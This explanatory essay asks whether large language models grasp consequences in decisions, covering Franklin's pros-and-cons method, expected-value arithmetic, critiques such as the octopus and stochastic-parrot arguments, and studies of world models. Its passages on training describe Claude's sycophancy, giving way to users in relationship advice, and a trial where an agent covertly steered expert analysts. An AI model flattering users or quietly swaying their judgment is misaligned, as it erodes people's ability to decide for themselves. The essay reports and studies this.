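# Whether large language models understand tradeoffs and consequences

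## What a good decision requires beyond a list of pros and cons

Current large language models can produce a clear list of the arguments for and against almost any choice, such as whether to take a job or have an operation. Choosing well also requires working out what each option would lead to and how likely that is, deciding how much each consequence matters, and then picking an option. People disagree about how far language models can do this, and some critics hold that a system that learned by predicting text cannot understand consequences at all.

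The dispute matters in practice because many people already bring their choices to these models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. How many of them want help with a decision depends on what one counts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed OpenAI's usage data and found that practical guidance was the largest category of consumer requests in September 2026, at 28.1%, but that includes tutoring and how-to instructions. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the narrowest count, covering only conversations where people asked what they themselves should do, such as "Should I…?". These made up about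 38,000 of 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, or roughly 6%. Three quarters of them were about health, careers, relationships or money.

Some of these people want only the list. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that use the model as a "strategist", which lays out options or consequences and leaves the choice to the user, from those that use it as a "decision-maker", which picks or approves a course of action. The study analysed about 140,000 messages donated by 52 American users, dating from December 2022 to August 2026. Relative to other personal questions, decision-maker requests grew over the period and strategist requests shrank. Users ranked decision-maker requests fourth among their own habits, but these requests came first in the logs. Regular users who agreed to share their chats are a poor sample of the public. The distinction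 is still useful because a good list fully answers a strategist request but only part of a decision-maker request.

Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports on a British poll that the Social Market Foundation released in October 2026. Over half of the adults who had asked AI about their relationships or other personal matters rated its help above what friends or family had given them. These ratings are closer to a measure of output quality (how clear, complete and convincing a text is) than of decision quality (how good a choice is given what the person knew and wanted at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards).

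Language models increasingly make choices without a person reading their text first. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a line of "always-on agents", which its *Introducing dots* presents as able to work on their own across projects and everyday tasks. When such an agent places an order or cancels a booking, there may be nobody to weigh the considerations it lists.

### How a language model works

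A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At its core is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually followed. The training procedure then nudges the adjustable numbers so as to reduce the loss

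$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss falls when the network gives more probability to what people in fact wrote. To produce new text, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in this stage aims at good decisions as such. A foolish recommendation that many people write down is as good a target for prediction as a wise one.

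Developers therefore train the network further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model, or an automatic check such as running code to see whether it works.

Anthropic used a separate copy of Claude to grade Claude's relationship advice during training. Claude had shown sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of guidance conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back more often in relationship conversations, and Claude was more likely to give way when they did. Anthropic therefore built artificial relationship scenarios around the ways people push back and had Claude write two responses to each. The separate copy graded how well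 the responses kept to the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half its predecessor's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance, but Anthropic cautions that many other things changed between the two models and that it cannot credit the drop to this training alone.

How well a model learns to weigh decisions depends heavily on the grader used in training. A grader can test code by running it, but has no comparable test for advice on whether someone should leave a marriage. If the grader cannot distinguish careful weighing from good phrasing, training will reward both equally.

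Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, a model can multiply a probability by a loss, write down the result, and compare it with another number a few lines later, instead of having to reach a verdict in one step.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools and receives the results. The surrounding software gives the model a description of the tools, such as a web search, a spreadsheet or an ordering system. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Mistakes also carry over, so a bad order at step three becomes part of the situation at step four.

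### The parts of a decision

In 1772 Joseph Priestley, the chemist and minister, asked Benjamin Franklin whether he should leave his congregation in Leeds to work for Lord Shelburne. Franklin's reply is the most famous advice on pros and cons, and Priestley's case has all the parts of a decision.

A good decision starts with identifying the options. Priestley could accept the offer, refuse it, or perhaps bargain for better terms. He could not choose an option he hadn't thought of, however carefully he compared the others. The direct effect of an option is what it changes before anyone or anything reacts. If Priestley accepted, he would get a new income and leave his pulpit. Second-order effects follow from the direct effect through people's reactions, feedback and delayed harms. For example, the congregation would find another minister, so he could not return to his post.

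Most effects are uncertain, so a good decision requires estimating their probabilities. A patron may lose interest, and the chance of that affects how much the salary is really worth. A good decision also requires weights, meaning how much each consideration counts in the choice. Priestley could not learn from any fact about Lord Shelburne how much to value free time for research against the company of old friends. An adviser has to get the weights from the person who will live with the result, by asking or inferring, or else assume them. Finally, the person deciding has to pick one option and act on it, which includes knowing when to stop deliberating, because letting an offer lapse has the same effect as refusing it.

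Decision analysis, the formal study of such choices, treats these parts as inputs whose quality one can examine. In *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision*, Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026) propose a framework for examining inputs from either people or models. Some evidence suggests that models need help even with naming the objectives to be weighted. In *Human Expertise Improves AI Decision Quality*, Hunter reports on a study in the journal *Decision Analysis* in which generative AI helped define workable objectives for organisations, but the overall quality of those objectives fell short unless humans stepped in.

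A list of pros and cons covers the options and some of their effects. It usually omits how likely each effect is and how much it matters, and it doesn't commit anyone to a choice.

### Franklin's method

Franklin replied that he did not know enough about the circumstances to tell Priestley what to choose, but he could tell him how to choose. His method was to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and spend three or four days listing considerations as they came to mind. He would then estimate their weights and strike out reasons on opposite sides that seemed equal. If one reason for equaled two reasons against, for example, he would strike out all three. He would continue until it was clear which side outweighed the other, wait a day or two in case something new and important turned up, and then decide.

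The key step in Franklin's "moral or prudential algebra" is crossing out reasons on both sides, though people tend to remember only the two columns. Each strike removes the same weight from both sides, so what remains at the end is the original difference between them. Franklin was in effect computing a sum without writing down any numbers. He admitted that reasons cannot be weighed with algebraic precision, but he thought he judged better this way and was less likely to take a rash step.

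The modern version writes the numbers down. Suppose that the options differ in $n$ attributes, such as pay, free time and closeness to friends. Give option $a$ a score $v_i(a)$ on each attribute, say from 0 for the worst option available to 1 for the best, and give each attribute a weight $w_i$. The value of the option is the weighted sum

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(a),$$

and the best option is the one with the highest total. The ratio of two weights, $w_i / w_j$, is the exchange rate between two goods: how much of one it is worth giving up to get more of the other. (Whether a model holds to the same rate from one choice to the next is something that experiments can measure.)

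A weight means little without the range it applies to. Pay may matter more than free time when the salaries differ by half, but not when they differ by one percent. The formula also assumes that attributes add up independently, which isn't always true. For example, a large garden is worth less to someone whose new job leaves no daylight hours at home.

Franklin had no separate place for probability. A doubtful benefit simply had to get a smaller weight. Expected value keeps the two apart. If option $a$ can lead to several outcomes $s$, each with probability $p(s \mid a)$ and value $V(s)$, then

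$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\, V(s).$$

A good decision weights each outcome by its probability. When the outcomes are losses, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

### A worked example

A manufacturer needs a component and has two possible suppliers. Supplier A has a 10% chance of failing to deliver. Supplier B has a 2% chance and charges 30,000 more. This is a tradeoff, a choice in which each option is better than the other in some respect, so choosing either one means giving something up. The list of pros and cons is short, since A is cheaper and B is more reliable.

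Suppose a failed delivery would cost the manufacturer 400,000. Excluding the part of the price that is the same for both, the expected cost of A is 10% of 400,000, or 40,000. The expected cost of B is the extra 30,000 plus 2% of 400,000, or 38,000, so B is better. If a failure would cost 300,000 instead, the expected cost is 30,000 for A and 36,000 for B, so A is better. The better choice switches at the loss $L$ where the two expected costs are equal. Solving $0.10L = 30{,}000 + 0.02L$ gives $L = 375{,}000$.

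| Cost of a failure | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 | A |
| 375,000 | 37,500 | 37,500 | Equal |
| 400,000 | 40,000 | 38,000 | B |

The pros and cons are word for word the same in every row, and describing them at greater length would not show which supplier to use. The choice depends on how much reducing the risk of failure is worth. B reduces that risk by eight percentage points for 30,000, or 3,750 a point. That is worth paying if a failure costs 400,000, because each point is then worth 4,000, but not if a failure costs 300,000, because each point is then worth only 3,000.

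The probabilities matter just as much. With a failure cost of 400,000, B is better only if A's chance of failing is above 9.5%. An adviser who estimated that chance at 8% would recommend A, and the reasoning would look flawless. The mistake would waste only 2,000 on average, because A's actual chance of failing is close to the threshold. If a failure cost two million, choosing A would waste 130,000 on average.

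Expected cost also treats a 10% chance of losing 300,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 30,000. That is about right for a large company. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost 300,000 should count that loss for more than its face value, and may be right to pay for B even in the top row of the table. Decision analysts handle this by replacing amounts of money with utilities, which are numbers that represent how good or bad an outcome is for whoever bears it.

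So far, the example has assumed that nobody reacts to the decision. Suppose now that the 300,000 figure depends on the manufacturer being able to turn to B at short notice if A fails. But B is a small firm that needs this contract, and it leaves the market once A has won. A failure by A then costs, say, 420,000, which raises A's expected cost from 30,000 to 42,000. B's expected cost stays at 36,000, provided that A would still be available if B failed, so B becomes the better choice. If B might stay in the market even after losing the contract, then with these figures B is the better choice only when the chance of its leaving is above 50%.

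Foreseeing this corrects a number and can also add an option. The manufacturer might buy from A and give B a small standing order to keep it in business. If that worked and added less than 6,000 to the bill, it would be the best choice.

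## The argument that a predictor of text cannot understand consequences

In the supplier example, the right choice depended on foreseeing that the losing firm might leave the market. Some critics hold that a language model cannot foresee anything of the kind, however well it writes about it. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Developers train the model only to predict text.
2. The model learns only what that task demands.
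3. The task demands only a knowledge of which words tend to go together.
4. Understanding consequences demands a causal model, meaning an internal account of what changes what, and a causal model comes from acting in the world.

If all four are true, a model that warns about the losing supplier is producing the kind of sentence that people often write about suppliers. The warning may be right, but only in cases where people have already written similar warnings that were right.

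### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known source of this argument is *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. In it, Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. Text contains only expressions, so they argue that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn that relation.

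Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can still pass as B by sending the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has no past reply that would help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

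Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, took the same view of the larger models that followed. They wrote that a language model's text is not based on "any model of the world", and that the model stitches together word sequences according to how likely they are to combine. They called such a system a stochastic parrot. They argued that readers supply the text's coherence because they are used to dealing with people who mean something.

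Bender and Koller also cite experimental evidence from Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. Niven and Kao added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

Bender and Koller's paper is mainly about meaning, while the parrots paper is mainly about the risks and harms of large language models but also discusses meaning. Extending either paper's argument to decisions requires the further premise about causal models, which is only implicit in the bear episode.

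### What "understand" could mean

People who disagree about whether models understand consequences are often asking different questions. One is whether a model has any inner experience of grasping a point. John Searle's Chinese room, which Bender and Koller discuss, tends to raise this question. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and the answers look fine to people outside. Experiments on language models measure their outputs or the numbers inside the network, and there is no agreed way to infer experience from either. The question may matter a great deal for other reasons, but its answer doesn't change the manufacturer's expected costs.

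Understanding can also mean having an inner model, a representation inside the network that mirrors the structure of the situation and that the network uses to compute its answers. Researchers can test for this by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact about the situation from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the evidence is stronger if researchers also alter the activations and the output changes to match.

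Finally, understanding can mean reliably getting the right answer across many versions of a problem, including versions unlike those in training. Behavior alone is enough to test this reliability, and anyone who relies on a decision needs it. An inner model would be a reason to expect it to continue in new cases, where memorized phrases are of little use.

### Whether developers train models only to predict text

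"Predictor of text" was a fair description of GPT-2. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Current assistants fall outside that definition because developers also train them with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

The mathematics makes the difference plain. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe the usual goal of this later training as a high average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a complete response, $R$ the reward and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the pretrained model, the ideal result is

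$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')}}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives two responses the same probability, but one earns a reward two units higher. After ideal training, that response is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the reward comes from running a program or checking an answer, the training signal contains information about the response's consequences, beyond how people tend to write.

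Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to its own mistakes. In pretraining, the model always continues text that somebody else wrote, so it never has to recover from its own errors. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that models trained this way do not learn to handle errors that compound as they write, and that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers fixes this by training them on their own attempts.

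In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. Developers who reward a model when its code passes tests supply some of what the imagined model lacks, so the premise is now false, at least for programming.

A critic can reply that the formula multiplies the reward by $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A response that the pretrained model would almost never write is unlikely to come up and earn a reward, so reinforcement learning mostly selects from what text prediction made available. That seems right, but the argument then depends on what text prediction makes available. The critic can add that outcomes in training are narrow. When Anthropic trained Claude on relationship advice, the reward was another model's opinion of the text and did not depend on what happened in anyone's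 relationship.

### What predicting the next word demands

In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known reply to the claim that prediction needs only word patterns. He described a long detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the criminal, and the next word is the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that a reader has to understand the plot to predict that name well.

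A model can predict the culprit in a detective novel fairly well by simply choosing the kind of character such novels usually blame. Learning only these conventions would give it a lower loss than guessing at random, and following the clues would lower the loss further. The example therefore shows that working things out improves text prediction, but not that training produces a model that does so.

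Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained networks to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. The networks, known as Othello-GPT, were given lists of moves but not the board or the rules. Probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the networks' activations. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, although the input was the same. This is good evidence of an inner model in a system trained only to predict sequences, though Othello is a small domain with exact rules and complete records.

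A different worry is that a system that picks one word at a time cannot plan. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, argue that next-token training forces the model to commit to a single choice at every step, without exploring several plausible continuations. Blondel and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They compare next-token models with models that score a whole response at once, which look ahead by construction, and prove that each kind can be converted exactly into the other. Let $r(s,y)$ be the immediate score for adding token $y$ to the text $s$. The equivalent next-token model uses the score

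$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s') = \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s',y')},$$

where $s \oplus y$ is the text with $y$ added, and the probability of each token is proportional to $e^{q}$. (For the token that ends the response, $q$ is just $r$.) The term $V$ sums up the value of everything that could follow.

Suppose that two opening words each have an immediate score of 0 and two possible endings. The first word's endings both score 0, and the second word's endings score 2 and 0. Then $V$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for the first word and $\log(e^2+1)$, about 2.13, for the second. The model will choose the second word 81% of the time because it can lead to a higher-scoring ending, even though the two words have the same immediate score.

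Blondel and colleagues conclude that optimal next-token training would yield a model that looks ahead. Their theorem does not account for the errors of real training, and the exact conversion into a next-token model requires computation that grows exponentially with the length of the response. They checked the result on tiny artificial language models. The theorem also concerns text, so predicting how a paragraph about suppliers will end helps the manufacturer only if such paragraphs tend to end the way real dealings with suppliers do.

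Real models seem to plan over shorter distances. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small open models write sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights, then tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions got much worse as the distance between the activations and the guesses grew. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, the predictions improved as the sequence went on, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in one model and nearly all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues interpret this as planning that strengthens as a model's own text accumulates. They may be right, but each of these fits used 69 sequences and thousands of activations, which makes a close fit easy to get.

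### Good predictions from a wrong model

The critics' strongest evidence comes from networks that predict almost perfectly but still have the underlying situation wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show how this can happen. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and they may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

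Vafa and colleagues used taxi rides in Manhattan for their main experiment. They turned trips between real pickup and dropoff points into lists of directions, such as east and then north, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But when the researchers tried to draw the street maps implied by their networks' routes, the maps included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

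The faulty maps mattered when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's trips were valid. That fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to less than 10% when the chance was 10%. A driver with an accurate map could still have reached the destination, because a valid route always remained.

A network trained on random wanderings through the same streets did far better. Even when half its turns were replaced at random, 97% of its trips were valid. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello-GPT. The version trained on computer-generated games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately. All these networks learned by predicting the next token, so the objective alone cannot explain why some of them broke down. Experts' games and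 efficient routes contain few bad moves, and so little information about what to do after one. (The random-wandering network wasn't sound throughout either. Its map was also a tangle, and for about half of the locations tested it did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.)

Text may have the same gap. A business memoir describes the choices someone made, but has much less on what the rejected alternatives would have led to.

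Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could learn the law of gravity from orbits. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' next positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it on some examples of the gravitational force on planets and had it predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula that best described the network's predictions was different for each of five samples of solar systems and was never Newton's. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't depend on distance.

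The same researchers also trained Othello networks, which mostly chose legal moves but made little use of the board when learning new tasks about it. When they trained one of these networks to output the board, it often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. This fits the premise that a model learns only what its task requires. It is harder to reconcile with the premise that the task requires only surface patterns, because working out the legal moves requires knowing much of the board.

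Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighboring tokens stood for neighboring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, the network learned to represent the shape of the ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler had described orbits. When they limited it to the last two positions, a probe could read the gravitational force from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999).

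So a network can learn something like Newton's account from prediction alone. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions, and they kept the strength of the sun's pull the same in every orbit, which makes the problem easier. The network that fitted ellipses predicted better over long stretches, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would have kept it instead of the network with the causal account.

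### Potemkin understanding

Language models can also explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after the fake villages of Russian legend. The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so somebody who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that they understand.

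Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, to produce examples that met certain conditions, and to edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the line as not rhyming.

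Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure rate after a correct definition the potemkin rate. It was 0.40 for producing examples, 0.40 for editing and 0.55 for classifying. They doubled the classifying figure so that 1 would mean guessing, so the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. In a separate test, models judged examples they had produced themselves. Their incoherence scores, on the same doubled scale, ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

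These results are evidence that the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, lacked a stable ability. It is less clear whether only machines fail this way. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but still miss it in a story about a friend's failing restaurant. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not ask a comparison group of people the same questions.

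Somewhat newer models have a related problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, showed models long records of rock-paper-scissors and asked them to work out each player's strategy and continue the game. A simple statistical method identified every strategy from the same records, but the language models misidentified some and generally did worse with longer records. In 42% of the cases where they had the wrong strategy, the overall mix of moves was still within two percentage points of the right one, so checking the mix alone would have missed the error. Even when GPT-5 had identified a player's strategy correctly and just had to give the next move, it was right only 89.5% of the time.

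### Whether a causal model has to come from acting

Critics have a good reason to stress action. Suppose records show that firms with a standby supplier suffer more failed deliveries than firms without one, because mostly firms in risky trades pay for a standby. A predictor could use this pattern to guess, often correctly, which firms will have trouble. But a manufacturer that dropped its standby supplier because of this pattern would be worse off. Records of what happened are not generally enough to establish what would happen if someone acted differently, and the most direct way to find out is to try it.

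But a learner can rely partly on what others have tried. Most people know that arsenic kills because others have told them, and text is full of reports of experiments, lawsuits and failed businesses. The network that came to represent gravity was trained only on observations of orbits. The taxi network trained on random wandering never drove anywhere, but the turns in its data varied widely. These cases better fit a weaker premise, that a learner needs either evidence in which somebody varied the action or good assumptions about how things work. Agents can now also gather their own evidence by running a command and observing the result.

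Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a narrower claim, that prediction from data cannot replace causal theory. They argue that AI works from past data, while people can form a theory that the available data seem to contradict and then produce the evidence for it. Their main example is powered flight. The record of failed attempts gave little reason to expect success, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine had to do, and they used it to decide what to test. A model that only continued the writings of 1900 would probably have produced advice against trying.

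This is a serious objection to relying on a model for unprecedented choices. It is weaker for routine choices, such as picking between two suppliers, where past cases are a fair guide. It is also weaker against a system that can propose an experiment, run it and learn from the result, although that ability shows only that the system could test a theory, not that it could think of a good one.

### Prediction and judgment

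The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a similar-sounding claim but credit machines with much more ability. In *Prediction Machines* (2018) they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. A decision also needs judgment, meaning working out how much each possible result is worth, and they expect judgment to become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. In the formula for expected value, the machine supplies the probabilities $p(s \mid a)$ and people supply the values $V(s)$.

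On this view, a model could predict consequences perfectly and still be unable to choose. It might calculate the exact probability that each supplier will fail but lack the information to tell whether a failure would cost this manufacturer 300,000 or 400,000. The manufacturer can supply that figure in one sentence. Felin and Holweg's objection is more fundamental, since it would apply even if the manufacturer had supplied every cost.

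The line between prediction and judgment can move. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that a machine which has seen enough of a person's choices can start to predict that person's judgments. Language models have also learned a lot about what people usually care about, and will recommend a job or a supplier without asking how much each factor matters to the user. They probably weigh the factors much as most people would, so their recommendation would have suited Priestley poorly if he cared unusually little about money. The division of labor between prediction and judgment is therefore better read as advice about whose values should count than as a limit on what a model can produce.

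### What the 2026 proofs change

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, though they complained in their report (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

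The proof is a particular problem for the parrot argument. According to Bender, Gebru and colleagues, readers generously supply the meaning they find in a model's text. But a proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however fluent it is. The system also had no existing proof to copy, although people had done much of the groundwork. The proof therefore shows that a system which started out as a text predictor can do more than combine familiar phrases plausibly, and that it can work out what follows from what over a long argument.

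The octopus argument holds up better. Formal mathematics consists of rules for manipulating expressions, so a sufficiently clever octopus might learn to do it without ever learning what a coconut is. The theory is about physics, but the proof establishes that a mathematical object exists, which is different from predicting what will happen in a laboratory or a marketplace. The proof also has no bearing on inner experience.

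Success on problems with checkable answers matters for decisions if it carries over to choices whose answers can't be checked, and there is some reason to expect that it does. Long proofs take skills that decisions also use, such as keeping track of conditions and dropping a line of thought that leads to a contradiction. In Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study, DeepSeek's model gave the correct next move 52.5% of the time in its ordinary chat setting and 93.3% of the time in reasoning mode, and its developers probably didn't train it specifically for this game.

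Mancoridis and colleagues got more mixed results when they tested two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, built on the same pretrained network. The main difference is that R1 had much more reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples of a concept | 0.57 | 0.47 |
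| Producing examples | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Editing examples | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Incoherence about its own examples | 0.13 | 0.04 |

R1's gains were uneven. It was more self-consistent and perhaps better at classifying, but no better at producing examples and worse at editing them. This comparison covers one pair of models from early 2025, and later training may transfer better.

Decisions also differ from proofs because they start from estimates, such as the chance that supplier A will fail, rather than from accepted axioms. Training on checkable answers may even make such estimates worse. Jelassi and colleagues report that it worsens calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen. A slightly wrong probability was enough to reverse the manufacturer's choice of supplier, and a proof checker would not catch the error. Forecasting questions about real events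 can expose such errors, at least when someone later records the outcome.

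## How to test the decision instead of the prose

A large number of recorded outcomes can show that probabilities are wrong, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a year without an operation and a 5% chance with it, and the options are otherwise equal, having the operation is the right decision even if she then dies. Similarly, driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

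Decision quality depends on what the patient knew and wanted when she chose, so her later death doesn't change it. Output quality is a property of the text. A clear, thorough and moving letter urging her to refuse the operation would be better written than a note with the single word "Operate", but the note would be better advice.

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. One of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations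 of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

Scoring a language model by how its decisions turn out can mislead, because a worse adviser can get better results by luck. Suppose one adviser's choices turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50%. After one decision each, there is a 20% chance that the worse adviser is ahead and a 50% chance that the two are tied. After 100 decisions each, the worse adviser still has about a 7% chance of being ahead.

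### Whether expert readers can tell

A randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives a reason to doubt that we can test advice by seeing whether competent people accept it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what causes what. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or drop an advisory service for farms.

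*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method that the analysts had to make, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could compare farms by their levels of productivity or by how those levels changed. They could cover all the members or only the enrolled farms, and could count each farm equally or in proportion to its production.

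A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favor on each question, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

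The agent could persuade most of these experts to accept either answer, so an expert's acceptance is almost no evidence about which answer was better. Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake.

The agent also seems to have been useful. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. Analysts therefore had good reason to trust the agent's code, and may have extended that trust to questions with no correct answer.

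The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. A fifth coin flip set which recommendation the agent favored, and this moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent's leanings on the four questions of method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, but that analysis was exploratory. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

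### When the best answer is "I don't know"

People who read AI advice are also bad at declining to answer when that is the right choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so any drop in "I don't know" answers could not be sensible reliance on a good tool.

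In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used wrong answers that the researchers had prepared. People then declined 44% of the questions without AI answers and 3% with them.

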